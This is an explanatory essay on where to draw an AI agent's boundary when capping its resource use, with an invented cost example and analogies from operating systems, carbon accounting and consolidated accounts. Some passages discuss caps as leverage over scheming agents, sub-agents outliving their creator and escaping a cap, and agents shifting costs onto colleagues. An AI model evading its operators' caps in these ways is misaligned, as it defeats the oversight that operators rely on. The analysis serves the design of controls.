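# Drawing the boundary of an AI agent for resource accounting

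## What does a resource cap on an AI agent limit?

A resource cap is an upper limit on how much of a measured resource an AI agent may use. The resource can be money, running time, computing power, calls to outside services, or tokens, the short fragments of text that a language model reads and writes and that most providers use as the unit for billing. Applying a cap requires a record of use, called a ledger, and every ledger leaves out some uses. For example, *Setting Limits*, the manual page for the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, describes a cost limit whose ledger includes tokens multiplied by their prices but not the electricity for the computer that runs the test.

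A resource cap on an AI agent needs a boundary, a rule that determines which parts of the world belong to the agent and which to its environment. An agent can start other agents, buy services, schedule jobs for later and ask people for help, and its total resource use depends on which of these are counted. Leaving the boundary unstated would do little harm if everyone agreed on what belongs to the agent, but with AI agents there is no such agreement.

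### From the model to everything it steers

An AI agent is built around a model, a trained network that takes text in and puts text out. A model by itself answers once and stops, so developers add software that runs it in a loop. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop as planning a step, acting through the available tools, observing the outcome and repeating. It uses "harness" for the software that runs the loop and "scaffold" for the software that adds tools, memory and planning modules. The difference seldom matters in resource accounting, so "scaffold" can refer to all the software around a model that builds its prompts, keeps its memory, runs its tools and decides when it stops.

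A deployment is one model and scaffold as a given operator runs them, with that operator's credentials, accounts, hosting and permissions. Two firms can run the same model in the same scaffold and still have deployments that can do very different things. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) explains that, without any change to the model's parameters, a database can supply information that was absent from training, and an outside service can execute an operation that the model could otherwise only describe. A deployment may also be able to do things its operator has not authorised. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, points out that an agent's ability to spend money or delete a database does not mean it has permission to do so for every goal.

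Agents can also delegate, which means handing over a task together with part of their budget or permissions. A sub-agent is an agent that another agent starts, builds or hands work to. According to Reid and colleagues, commercial coding tools already routinely have one agent direct several workers on parallel sub-tasks. Foster notes that a sub-agent may outlive the agent that created it and go on pursuing a goal of its own.

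The widest candidate is the cooperating system, which consists of the deployment and the people, firms, tools and other agents whose actions its outputs steer. If an agent's email leads an employee to spend an afternoon on a task, the employee becomes part of that system.

### Why operators cap their agents

Most caps exist to control cost. In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) collected 63 confirmed cases of agents overrunning their operators' budgets in 21 open-source agent projects between 2023 and 2026. In the largest, a single user reported about $2,150 of unintended spending. The full catalogue has 110 entries because it also includes requests for missing budget controls and maintainers' admissions that such controls were absent. The most common mechanism is the retry loop (27 entries), in which an agent repeats a failing step and incurs a charge for each attempt. Another 11 entries involve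 an agent sending work to several sub-agents at once. Khan chose the projects partly because they showed signs of budget trouble, so the catalogue is evidence that overruns recur across independent projects, but not of how common they are.

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, tested whether five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, could track their own resource use. They recorded each model working through a task with no budget, then replayed the run turn by turn and asked the same model how much more it would need, with the option of declaring the task impossible. Across four kinds of task, every model underestimated what it still needed more often than it overestimated. On runs that ended in failure, the models still rated success as likely after 60% of the budget had been used. Stopping a run as soon as the model declared it impossible saved between 28% and 64%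 of the tokens on failed runs, and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Newer models may judge better, but these results give an operator good reason to keep the limit outside the agent.

Caps also limit damage. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with cyber agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, ties the risk from an agent to its privileges. In one of its scenarios, a firm gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's access, and alters contracts and approves payments without setting off an alert. The guidance recommends least privilege, meaning no more access than the task requires. A cap applies the same idea to how much an agent may use. With a cap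 on payments, the attacker could take only what remained under it.

Money is a poor measure of some harms, however. In another of the guidance's scenarios, an agent that installs security patches also deletes the firewall logs, because somebody asked it to and its permissions allowed it. This would use very few tokens, so no plausible spending cap would stop it. Foster therefore lists risk, meaning the probability of an unrecoverable error, alongside money, time and compute as possible ways to express a budget. He also wants limits enforced before an agent exceeds them. An operating system kills an ordinary program once it exceeds its limit, but by then an agent may already have spent the money or done something irreversible.

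Some writers hope that resource caps can do more than reduce spending and the size of accidents, and can limit what an agent does whatever its goals are. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, argues that any agent with goals needs resources, in a broad sense that includes licences and permissions. Whoever controls those resources therefore has leverage over what the agent can achieve, and ultimately over which actions it chooses, provided the agent can recognise that it will fail without them. This leverage doesn't depend on knowing the agent's goals. *Task-directed AGI*, an older entry in Arbital, an online encyclopaedia that covers AI alignment, presents a related idea. It describes a general AI that carries out orders of limited scope, each achievable with bounded effort and resources, in contrast to one whose goals would always be better served by more resources.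 *Bounded AI might be viable*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, asks whether it would be enough to keep a system's impact reliably bounded and interruptible even if the system were scheming against its operators.

These arguments are about principle, and they hold only for resources that the controller actually controls. If an agent can get the same help from a colleague or a free service, closing its account does little to limit it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* cautions that more resources do not always mean more harmful influence, since they may be irrelevant to the task or may go into verification and monitoring. It also warns that access tends to change after launch, when operators widen a system's role or the system obtains further assistance, so the initial restrictions are incomplete evidence of later ones.

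The purpose of a cap affects which resources its accounting can leave out. A firm that only wants to control its bill can ignore resources it isn't billed for, but a firm that hopes to limit what its agent can bring about has to count those too.

### The three parts of a cap

A resource cap limits an agent to using at most an amount B of some resource. It has three parts: the resource, the number, and the subject, whose use counts towards the number. People who write caps usually specify the resource and the number carefully but just call the subject "the agent".

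The resource can be more than one thing at a time. Lin and colleagues separate an internal budget, the tokens that the model generates, from an external budget, the money, time or stock that its actions commit. If c(t) is the number of new tokens at turn t, the internal constraint for a run of T turns is

c(1) + c(2) + … + c(T) ≤ B.

The external cost of a turn consists of several quantities, each with its own limit. In the warehouse simulation, these are dollars, weeks, and storage space multiplied by the weeks goods occupy it. An agent can stay well within one limit while exceeding another, so "at most B" stands for a set of limits, one per resource.

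Anthropic's *Session budgets* documents a platform on which an operator can set a dollar ceiling for a session, a single run of an agent. The platform adds up model tokens at list price, web searches at $10 per thousand and running time at $0.08 an hour, and compares the total with the ceiling before each request to the model. It lets a request in progress finish, so a session with a 50-cent ceiling can stop at 53 cents. The overshoot is at most one request for each thread of work running in parallel, so an operator can plan for it.

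Software that enforces a cap must also settle whose spending counts toward it, though this question gets less attention. Docker's *Budget*, the documentation for the software company's agent tool, is unusually explicit that all agents in a run share one budget. If each agent had its own allowance, a run could raise its total limit by starting more sub-agents, and a 50-cent cap would permit $5 across ten of them. Anthropic likewise gives all the threads of a session a single budget. But when an operator attaches a budget to a deployment, Anthropic's term for a standing set-up that starts sessions, the platform copies the cap onto every session. A $20 cap then allows $20 per session, so thirty sessions may cost $600.

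In some systems, what a cap limits depends on what the software measures. UK AISI's software can limit an agent's working time, but its clock can miss background processes. Its cost limit also excludes model calls by certain built-in monitors and reviewers, so the reported cost of a test can exceed the cap. In the developer kit that Anthropic's *Cost tracking* covers, one field of the final report counts only the main loop's tokens, while another gives a dollar estimate that includes sub-agents. Both numbers are correct, but a reader who takes the token count for the agent's total will underestimate its usage whenever the agent has delegated work.

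### The Cartesian boundary

In an idealised picture used by theorists of agency, it would be clear what a resource cap applies to. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Cartesian agent-environment boundary*, defines a Cartesian setup as one in which the agent receives sensory information from the environment and sends motor outputs to it, and nothing else passes between them. The name recalls Descartes, who held that mind and matter are separate substances. Arbital's *Cartesian agent* gives the usual formal version, in which the agent and the environment are two distinct Turing machines (abstract computers). The output of each is the input of the other, and they do not interact in any other way.

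Yudkowsky illustrates the border with two ways of violating it. Eating a psychedelic mushroom gives a person new sensations and also alters the computations by which the person thinks. An agent that drops an anvil on its own head destroys the thing that would have received the pain signal. Neither event could occur in a Cartesian world, where the environment can only send the agent information, which the agent reads in a fixed format.

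In such a world, an accountant could measure the agent's resource use at the border, counting what happens inside and what the agent sends out. A real AI agent has no such border, because its parameters, prompts and memory files sit on ordinary computers in the same world it acts on. Its operator, an intruder or the agent itself can change or erase them, and the agent can start work on other machines, which also have no border separating them from the rest of the world.

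### A report for $100

The following case is invented. A firm sets an agent to write a market report and caps it at $100. The agent runs on the firm's accounts, can start sub-agents, pay for outside tools, schedule cloud jobs and send email to staff. It delivers the report, and these are the costs connected with the work:

| What happened | Cost | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's main loop calls the model | $20 | The firm |
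| Three sub-agents call models | $45 | The firm |
| The agent pays fees for outside tools, $10 of which goes to one vendor | $30 | The firm |
| That vendor's own AI agent uses compute on the job | $80 | The vendor |
| A cloud job that the agent scheduled runs after the task has ended | $25 | The firm |
| A colleague, persuaded by the agent's email, works on the report for three hours | $150 | The firm, through her salary |
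| The same colleague buys a dataset for the report | $60 | The colleague, on her own card |

Suppose an AI agent has a spending cap of 100 and all the spending figures are known. Did the agent keep to its cap?

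## What does each candidate boundary count?

The agent stayed within its $100 cap if we draw its boundary at the model or the scaffold, but exceeded it if we draw the boundary at the deployment or the cooperating system.

| Boundary | Costs inside it | Total | $100 cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The main loop's model calls ($20) | $20 | Kept |
| Scaffold | Also the sub-agents' model calls ($45) and the tool fees ($30) | $95 | Kept |
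| Deployment | Also the cloud job that ran after the task ($25) | $120 | Broken |
| Cooperating system | Also the vendor's compute beyond its fee ($70), the colleague's time ($150) and her dataset ($60) | $400 | Broken |

The vendor's agent used $80 of compute, but the firm's fee already covered $10 of that, so the widest count adds only $70. None of the four totals equals the $270 the firm pays ($120 for the deployment plus $150 of the colleague's salary), because a boundary determines whose use is counted, which can differ from who pays for it.

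### The model: $20

The narrowest boundary contains only the trained network and the computing it does to turn a prompt into an answer. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) explains why so little of an agent's resource use falls inside it. The paper describes current agents as a learned core that produces text, joined to an engineered runtime that acts on that text. The two communicate only through text. The runtime supplies a prompt listing the available tools and the results so far, and the model returns some reasoning and a request in a fixed format, which the runtime carries out.

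The paper calls the interface between the two parts the Cartesian cut. It divides what most people would call the agent, unlike Yudkowsky's Cartesian boundary, which separates a whole agent from its environment.

A model that writes "buy this dataset" has used only the tokens in that sentence, and the purchase happens only if the runtime carries it out. The runtime also controls stopping rules, retries, rate limits and the list of permitted tools, and the model has access only to what the runtime writes about them in the prompt. The same model could therefore cost $2 in a runtime that stops after one failed attempt and $20 in one that makes ten attempts.

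The company that runs the model can measure this use best, because it counts the tokens going in and coming out. Everyone else depends on its figures. Khan lists truthful usage reporting by the provider as an assumption behind every customer-side budget tool, and points to bug reports in which usage figures were missing. Reasoning models also write out hidden working before they answer. Providers bill for these hidden tokens, but the customer's limit on the length of the answer does not restrict them, so the customer can't calculate a call's maximum cost in advance.

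Providers use the model boundary when they price tokens or limit the length of a reply. Lin and colleagues also used it to define their internal budget, and two of their tasks had caps of 2,500 and 3,500 tokens.

There is also some doubt about what "the model" refers to. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a survey of how organisations identify AI agents, identifies a model with the trained artefact, so two deployments running the same parameters are running the same model. If the three sub-agents use the same model as the main loop, their $45 also counts toward the model, for a total of $65. Every other customer's use of that model would count too, and nobody would want to charge that to this agent. The $20 figure makes sense only for one model in one running loop, and the scaffold runs that loop.

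The cut may also be moving. According to *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI*, training on long sequences of tool use teaches models when to stop, which tool to choose and how to recover from errors, all of which developers used to write into the runtime. The paper predicts that this drift will continue unless someone pushes against it, and that companies will sell more agents with the scaffold built in. If the forecast is right, more of the decisions that lead to resource use will come from inside the model, although a runtime will still have to carry them out.

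### The scaffold: $95

A count at the scaffold includes everything the software does on the task: the main loop, the sub-agents and the fees for outside tools. This is the natural count for a developer because the scaffold's design has a large effect on cost. Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, compared the source code of 13 open-source coding agents and found that they offered the model anywhere from no tools to 37 kinds of action. They also used seven strategies for shortening overlong conversations. These strategies affect cost because sending the whole history with every call adds a charge for the old text each time. Rombaut cites earlier measurements in which input grew steadily with the number of calls, and failed attempts used up to four times the resources of successful ones.

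To count at this level, a developer needs a ledger for each run. Microsoft, in an account of a cost-control system called TokenOps, defines a run as one task from its first model call to its last, including every sub-agent. Its model cost is

cost of a run = sum over all calls of (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price).

The number of calls is roughly the number of steps in the loop multiplied by the number of sub-agents working in parallel.

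Most gateways, the checkpoints that count or refuse spending, do not keep such a ledger. They charge each request separately to an API key, the code that tells a provider which account is calling. A single run may use several keys and providers, and one key may serve many runs. Microsoft acknowledges that a budget on a key can cap a whole run if every call in the run uses that key. Its own solution attaches a run identifier to every call and records all the calls in one shared ledger. Before each call, a thin layer of code reads the run's total and then allows the call, shrinks it, sends it to a cheaper model or refuses it.

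In the first version of the system, a research agent and a summary-writing agent worked on the same run in separate processes under a $2 cap. Each process kept its own counter, starting at zero, so together the agents could spend $4 while every check passed. Microsoft fixed this bug by moving the count into a ledger that both agents read and write.

In Microsoft's test of the finished system, the average cost of a run fell from $0.068 to $0.014, and the share of runs that finished within the cap rose from 67% to 96%. The test had only 27 trials and compared the system with runs that had no controls, so it shows that the ledger works but not that it beats other ways of limiting cost. Microsoft also notes that a cost cap doesn't measure whether an answer is right.

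Resource accounting for a run can cover more than tokens. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes a runtime that records tool calls, bytes read and written, processor time and peak memory, and counts each use against the process responsible and all of its ancestors. A file that a sub-agent reads therefore also counts against the main agent's limit.

A study of coding agents suggests how much a ledger of tokens and fees leaves out. *AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) recorded 144 runs of one scaffold with two different models. Between 55% and 60% of the time went on running tools and starting up rather than on the model. Memory use sat at about 185 megabytes but could jump to between two and four gigabytes when a tool ran, while processor use averaged less than 14% of one core. Memory was therefore the scarce resource, which a token count would not show. A machine with 128 gigabytes could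 hold only 32 to 64 such agents if each had room for its peak.

In *AgentLens*, Hong (2026) ran ten frameworks, or ready-made scaffolds, on the same 11 coding tasks. Hong argues that neither of the usual units of computer accounting, the single request and the container, fits an agent. The request suits a web service because nearly all the work for a request happens between its arrival and the reply. An agent does much of its work between requests to the model, and keeps its memory occupied while it waits for the next answer. A container is an isolated package in which a program runs with its own files and limits. Its total includes the agent's local work, but does not show whether a tool, a retry or the framework's own housekeeping caused it.

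Hong's measurements support the argument. The agents spent between 47% and 78% of their time waiting for the remote model, and did their local work in short bursts. The MetaGPT framework started a median of 117.2 programs for each tool call, while the CAMEL framework started 3. The choice of framework accounted for 52.95% of the variation in peak memory, and the choice of task for 4.22%. The framework accounted for about 23% of the variation in processor time, and most of the rest came from differences between runs.

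No single resource was a good proxy for the others either. The correlation between peak memory and the number of programs started was only 0.13. Similarly, in *GateTruth* (2026), which tested models on chip-design tasks, Claude Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Pro each used about 200,000 tokens on a typical task, but Haiku took 112 seconds and Gemini took 656. Both studies of machine use looked at coding agents, which run many tests and install software, so an agent that writes market reports would probably put less load on its machine.

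In the invented example, the scaffold's ledger leaves out the $25 cloud job because the job ran after the last model call, when the run as Microsoft defines it was over. A developer could extend the run's identifier to scheduled jobs, but every cloud service the agent can use would then have to pass the identifier on.

### The deployment: $120

The deployment boundary includes the credentials and accounts that the operator gives the agent, so it counts whatever the agent starts with them, regardless of when the charge occurs. The cloud job counts because the agent scheduled it and it ran on the firm's account.

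Two recent proposals take the deployment as the unit for judging agents. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, define a configured system

S = (M, H, E, U),

where M is the model and H the harness, which in their usage covers prompts, memory, tools, retries and the handling of credentials. E is the environment in which the system acts, and U is the user or institution that gives it a goal and the authority to pursue it. Their reason for the definition is that a change in the commands available to a model can change the results while the model stays the same, so a score belongs to the whole configuration.

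Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft, propose a standard record of what a bank's agent may do and what contains it. The record attaches to a deployment, which they identify by at least seven things:

- the model and its version
- the harness and its policy settings
- the catalogue of tools
- the credentials and roles
- the operating environment, including hosting
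- the accountable owner
- the time at which this configuration was in force

The record is attached to the deployment because the maker of a product can't say what a bank's copy will be able to reach. The bank decides that when it chooses the credentials and settings.

Both proposals are about evidence of reliability, not methods for counting spending, but the list from Hsu and colleagues would suit a cap well in one respect, because it includes an owner who can answer for the total. The entry for time would need more care. In their scheme, a model update or a new tool can invalidate the record, because the evidence was about the old configuration. If an accountant applied a cap to the same identity, every update would create a new agent with a fresh $100. A cap on a deployment therefore needs a rule for carrying the balance over between versions.

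Agents that staff build on a shared platform are harder to fit into this scheme. Hsu and colleagues report that 20,000 employees of the bank BNY are building agents on its in-house platform. They propose giving such a platform a separate profile instead of treating it as a deployment, because its tools vary from session to session and its agents come and go. The profile sets a ceiling on how much autonomy any session may have and which kinds of action it may take, and each hosted agent inherits this ceiling. The ceiling does not cover money. If every agent had its own $100 cap, the platform's total would still depend on how many agents the staff created.

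A cap on an agent can also be ambiguous when many copies are running. Otsuka and colleagues distinguish the identity of the model from that of the agent, which is a configuration with its own instructions and tool permissions, and that of the workload, which is one running process. They also distinguish delegated identity, the authority that a person or organisation has passed on. One agent may run as thousands of workloads at once, so a $100 cap "on the agent" could mean $100 for all of them together or $100 for each. The same difference arises when Anthropic's platform copies a deployment's cap onto every session, because the cap then limits each session and not their total.

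The operator can measure a deployment's use by adding up several bills, which in the example come from the model provider, the tool vendors and the cloud service. This works only if each bill shows which agent made the charge, and often it doesn't. Otsuka and colleagues cite a finding that 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared API keys, while only 21.9% give agents their own identities. When two agents share a key, the provider's bill shows only their combined spending on it. The firm in the example could arrive at $120 only if the report-writing agent had credentials that nothing else used, or if someone had tagged the charges.

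### The cooperating system: $400

The cooperating system is the only boundary that includes every effect of the agent's outputs, because those effects define it. It includes the vendor's compute and the colleague's afternoon as well as the model calls, because the agent's outputs caused all three.

Leaving these costs out makes the narrower totals easy to change. If the agent had tried to buy the $60 dataset itself, the cap would have stopped the purchase, because it would have brought the scaffold's ledger to $155. The colleague bought it instead, so the ledger stayed at $95 even though the report used the dataset. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* argues more generally that a system that can only advise can still influence what people do by changing what they believe, which options they consider and what they prioritize. An agent can move costs off its ledger this way without intending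 to avoid its cap, just by asking for help as a good employee might.

Some writers have good reasons for drawing a tighter boundary. Zhu and Cai exclude the people a system affects, because they may bear the consequences without having delegated any authority or operated anything. They want these people to have separate channels for notice, complaint and remedy. A colleague who reads an email and decides to help has used her own judgement, and counting her three hours as the agent's treats her like one of its tools. Deciding when that is fair would require a test for attributing outsiders' spending to the agent.

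Even if everyone agreed to use this boundary, no one would have all the records needed to add up the costs inside it. The vendor knows what its own agent's compute cost but has no reason to tell the firm. The $60 is on the colleague's card statement. The firm's payroll shows that it paid her for the afternoon, but not that she spent it on the report. Her email carries no identifier that would link these records to the run. She might also have done some of the work anyway, in which case only part of the $150 is attributable to the agent.

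The chain of effects has no obvious end either. The vendor's agent may have paid a supplier, and the colleague may have asked a friend for advice. The total of $400 is exact only because the example lists every cost.

None of the systems described here keeps a ledger this wide. The profile that Hsu and colleagues propose covers part of that scope. If an agent can communicate with a second agent, the profile must include what the second agent may do on the first agent's behalf. The profile therefore includes the second agent's permissions but not its spending, and it does not extend to a colleague who receives an email.

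### Why wider counts are harder to enforce

To enforce a cap, someone must be able to refuse a use before it happens. The further the boundary extends from the model, the fewer uses anyone can refuse.

At the model, the provider can stop a reply at a set length on its own machines, and the customer's software can't bypass that limit. Khan notes, however, that a provider's cap can't cover spending with another provider. At the scaffold, the developer's own code can refuse the next call, but only if every call passes through that code. *GateTruth* checks its budget only between calls, so it can overshoot in the same way as Anthropic's session ceilings. Code that counts steps instead of money does worse. When Khan ran agents with step limits, they overshot a small dollar cap by up to 1395%.

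A developer can avoid overshooting the budget by setting aside the most a call could cost before making it, but this leaves money unused. The default method in Khan's tool set aside four to six times what calls actually cost, so an agent with $20 left might have to turn down a call that would have cost $5.

For a whole deployment, the operator can withdraw credentials or close accounts. This stops future spending, but a month-end bill arrives too late to prevent the charges on it. In the cooperating system, the firm can ask or order the colleague not to spend her afternoon on the report. It cannot decline a charge on her own card or limit the vendor's compute.

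Money is a partial exception. Khan describes payment services that work at the network level and reject requests once an agent's wallet is empty. A prepaid wallet holding $100 would limit total spending to $100 across all suppliers that charge it immediately, whichever program placed the order. For those suppliers, a cap on the whole deployment could be as firm as a cap on the scaffold. The wallet would not limit spending on a cloud service that bills later, or the use of a colleague's time.

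An operator can combine the approaches by setting a hard limit on the scaffold and monitoring everything beyond it more loosely. In the example, the hard limit would cover $95 of the $400. Lowering the limit to $50 would not directly reduce the other $305, and might increase it by pushing more work onto colleagues.

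## How do existing accounting rules decide whose use it is?

Engineers, accountants and legislators have drawn similar boundaries before. Operating systems need rules for which program to charge for processor time, companies need rules for which emissions and debts to report as their own, and European AI law needs rules for which computation belongs to a model. These rules serve different purposes, but each has put some items in the wrong account or left them out entirely.

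### Servers that work for many clients

An operating system shares one computer among many programs and records what each uses. Most systems keep this record per process, meaning per running program. Banga, Druschel and Mogul (1999), in *Resource Containers*, argued that this gives the process two roles that can be separated. A process is a protection domain, which stops programs from interfering with one another, and a resource principal, the party the system charges for resource use.

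For a simple program that does one thing, the same unit can do both jobs. But a single web server process may handle thousands of connections at once. The system records them all as one user, so the server can't give a paying customer priority or hold back a client that is trying to exhaust the machine. The kernel, the core of the operating system, also does some of the work when data arrives from the network, and systems of the time charged that work to whichever process happened to be running, or to nobody. One request can also involve several processes, for example when the server starts a helper program to build a page.

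Banga and colleagues proposed a separate account, called a resource container, for each activity, such as one client's connection. These containers are unrelated to the isolated software packages that Hong measured. When a connection arrives, the server creates a container and assigns it a thread, which is one strand of execution inside a process. The kernel then charges that container for everything the thread does, including network processing. When the thread turns to another client, the server moves it to that client's container. If a helper program has to build the page, the server passes it the container, so the kernel charges the helper's work to the client's account even though a different process does it.

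Containers can also sit inside other containers, and the outer container's limits apply to everything inside it. An administrator can therefore cap a web server's total resource use without knowing how the server divides its resources among requests. Docker's single budget for all the agents in a run works the same way.

The extra accounting took very little time on the modified version of Digital UNIX that Banga and colleagues tested. Moving a thread to another container took about one microsecond, while serving even the quickest request took 105. Creating a new container for every request left the server's speed effectively unchanged.

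Their measurements of the unmodified system show how charging the wrong account can slow a server. When they sent it four simultaneous requests for pages that helper programs had to build, each needing about two seconds of processor time, the main server was left with 40% of the processor and its output of ordinary pages fell to 44% of the maximum. An earlier fix, which charged network processing accurately to the process that caused it, made matters worse. The accounting error had been giving the main server more than an equal share, and without it the main server got the same share as each helper. More precise measurement didn't help because the processor time was still charged to the wrong party.

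The design has a weakness when somebody wants to restrain the program, because the program chooses which account each thread charges. Banga and colleagues acknowledge that a practical version would need rules on who may alter a container, but they leave those rules out for lack of space. Their design lets a process detach a container from its parent. A container whose parent disappears also ends up with no parent, and so presumably with no limit from above. A sub-agent that outlived the agent that created it could escape a cap the same way.

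Shared services also make the scheme harder to apply. A database may answer requests from many customers inside its own processes, and it can charge the right customer only if each request identifies the account to charge. In *Virtual Services* (2000), Reumann, Mehra and colleagues addressed this problem for companies that host many business clients on the same machines. They gave each hosted service its own budget and tried to stop one client's use of a shared database from slowing down the others.

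### The same tonne in several companies' accounts

Much of the greenhouse gas that a company causes is emitted by other companies. The most widely used rules for dividing these emissions among companies come from the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a partnership between the World Resources Institute and the World Business Council for Sustainable Development. The current edition of its *Corporate Standard* dates from 2004.

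A company that follows the standard first decides which operations to count as its own, using one of three methods. Under equity share, it counts a share of each operation's emissions equal to its economic interest in that operation. Under operational control, it counts all the emissions of any operation where it has full authority to set operating policies, and none from the rest. Under financial control, it counts all the emissions of any operation whose financial and operating policies it can direct for its own economic benefit, or a proportional share if it holds that control jointly with partners.

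WBCSD illustrates the difference with an invented group called Holland Industries. These are the percentages of four operations' emissions that Holland would report:

| Operation | Equity share | Operational control | Financial control |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuickFix | 43% | 100% | 100% |
| Nallo | 56% | 0% | 0% |
| Kahuna Chemicals | 33.3% | 100% | 33.3% |
| BGB | 41.5% | 0% | 50% |

Holland owns less than half of QuickFix but controls it, and owns more than half of Nallo without controlling it. If each operation emitted 1,000 tonnes, Holland would report 1,738 tonnes under equity share, 2,000 under operational control and 1,833 under financial control. These totals are fairly close, but they include different emissions.

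WBCSD encourages companies to keep accounts on both an equity and a control basis, and does not claim that one method is correct. Equity share assigns emissions to whoever profits from them. Governments usually want operational control, because a plant's operator has to comply with the law. Managers also tend to prefer control, because it is unfair to hold them accountable for a plant they don't run.

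Next, the company sorts its emissions into three scopes. Scope 1 covers emissions from sources that it owns or controls, such as its own boilers and vehicles. Scope 2 covers emissions from generating the electricity it buys and uses. Scope 3 covers all other emissions that result from its activities but come from sources belonging to others, such as the production of the materials it buys. The 2004 edition requires companies to report scopes 1 and 2 and leaves scope 3 optional.

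The scopes report the same gas more than once by design. In one of WBCSD's examples, a generator emits 20 tonnes to produce 100 megawatt-hours of electricity. A utility buys the power through a trader, loses 5 megawatt-hours in its own wires and sells the other 95 to a customer. If everyone reports everything the scopes allow, the accounts look like this, in tonnes:

| Company | Scope 1 | Scope 2 | Scope 3 |
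|---|---|---|---|
| Generator | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Utility | 0 | 1 | 19 |
| Customer | 0 | 19 | 1 |
| Total | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Each column adds up to the 20 tonnes emitted, but the whole table adds up to 60, so total emissions must be calculated from a single column. The customer's row shows the emissions it could influence.

This works only if all companies set their boundaries the same way. GHG Institute's *Myth busting* points out that the rule that no two companies share a scope 1 tonne fails in practice when they choose different methods. Suppose Holland reports by operational control and its partner in Nallo reports by equity share. Holland then counts none of Nallo's emissions and the partner counts 44%, so the remaining 56% appears in neither company's scope 1. With the same choices at QuickFix, Holland would report 100% and its partner 57%, a total of 157%. WBCSD accepts double counting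 in voluntary reports that disclose their method, but not in emissions trading schemes.

Leaving scope 3 out of a mandatory count also gives companies a reason to move emissions into it. In 2013 the United Kingdom began requiring its listed companies to report scopes 1 and 2 but not scope 3, which the government thought would cost businesses too much. Deng, Hung and Wang (2024), in *The Effect of Mandatory Carbon Disclosure Along Global Supply Chains*, compared 321 affected firms with 522 firms from elsewhere in Europe from 2008 to 2018. Relative to the comparison group, the UK firms' scope 1 and 2 emissions fell, their estimated scope 3 emissions rose by 4.3%, and their total barely changed. That rise was enough to cancel the reduction because scope 3 is usually far larger, averaging 11.4 times scopes 1 and 2 combined according to an estimate the paper cites.

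Fewer than 6% of these firms disclosed scope 3, and a data company estimated the rest, so Deng and colleagues also looked at the suppliers' own direct emissions. These rose at the UK firms' foreign suppliers but not at the comparison firms' foreign suppliers, and they fell at UK suppliers, which also had to report. This pattern is consistent with the UK firms moving emissions to places where nobody had to report them. The result comes from a working paper, and an earlier study with a narrower sample found no change in scope 3.

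Other evidence also suggests that companies move emissions from scope 1 to scope 3. UCLA Anderson Review describes an analysis in which companies that disclosed their emissions had about 40% lower scope 1 emissions than companies that did not, but almost 4% higher estimated scope 3 emissions and a higher total. Disclosing companies may differ from the others in many ways, so this comparison can't show that disclosure caused the shift. *Outsourcing Climate Change* uses import records and also finds that firms shift emissions to foreign suppliers instead of investing in reductions.

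Scope 2 rules let companies buy certificates for renewable electricity and use them to report lower emissions. The University of Edinburgh Business School (2025) objects that the rules require no causal relationship between a company and the clean power it claims. A company can therefore report lower emissions without causing any generator to burn less fuel.

In GHG Protocol's *Corporate Standard Revisions* (2025), the working group proposes abolishing equity share, which only 2% of companies used when disclosing their emissions to the reporting organisation CDP in 2023. The group would recommend financial control, keep operational control as an option and make scope 3 reporting compulsory. These proposals aren't final, and GHG Protocol (2026) plans to merge its standard with that of the International Organization for Standardization and consult on the result in the second quarter of 2027.

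### Power over a company and a stake in its results

The carbon rules borrowed their idea of financial control from company accounts, where it determines which other companies' debts and profits a company must show as its own. A parent company publishes consolidated accounts, which present the parent and its subsidiaries as one business and cancel out the dealings between them. The international standard IFRS 10 requires the parent to include every company it controls. A parent controls another company if it has power over that company, is exposed to returns that vary with the company's performance, and can use its power to affect those returns.

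The link between power and returns matters when different people hold them. A fund manager who picks investments for a fixed fee has power over the fund but little stake in the result, while a small shareholder has a stake but no power. Neither controls the fund for consolidation purposes, so neither includes it in their accounts.

The test gives the actual relationship priority over the legal form. WBCSD's version takes into account voting rights, including rights that the company or others could acquire but do not yet have, so a company can have financial control with less than half the shares. A group may also own most of a venture and still be unable to run it, for instance when a minority partner has a veto on the board. The oil company Royal Dutch/Shell chose to report emissions by operational control partly for this reason.

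Accountants also have treatments between full inclusion and none. Under the rules WBCSD summarised for its 2004 edition, a company included 100% of a subsidiary's income and debts, then showed a deduction for the other owners' share. If it had significant influence over another company but not control, it recorded only its share of that company's profits and net assets. If it had neither, it recorded only the dividends it received.

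The collapse of the American energy company Enron in 2001 showed how easily a company can get around a numerical test. Enron kept debts out of its accounts by placing them in special-purpose entities, companies set up for a single transaction. American practice at the time let a sponsor leave such an entity out of its accounts if, among other conditions, outside investors had put in equity worth at least 3% of the entity's assets. Enron could arrange that small outside stake and remain heavily exposed to the entity's losses. It restated its accounts after concluding that some of the entities had failed even this test.

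The three-part test in IFRS 10 contains no such percentage, so there is no threshold for a company to stay just below. But the test relies on judgement, and two accountants may reach different answers about the same company. Under the revision of the GHG Protocol's carbon rules, each company would count the emissions of whatever it already consolidates in its financial statements. The rules would list no criteria of their own, so the emissions count would depend on the same judgements.

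Parts of the test fit AI agents well. An agent that starts sub-agents, writes their instructions and can stop them has power over them. But the agent owns and earns nothing, so it has no returns in the accountant's sense. The firm that operates it pays the bills and gets the report. An accountant could replace "exposure to returns" with the question of whether the agent's result depends on the other party's work. However, this leaves out the financial incentive. A parent company has a financial reason to watch the subsidiaries whose losses it bears, and an AI agent need not have one.

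### The computation behind a trained model

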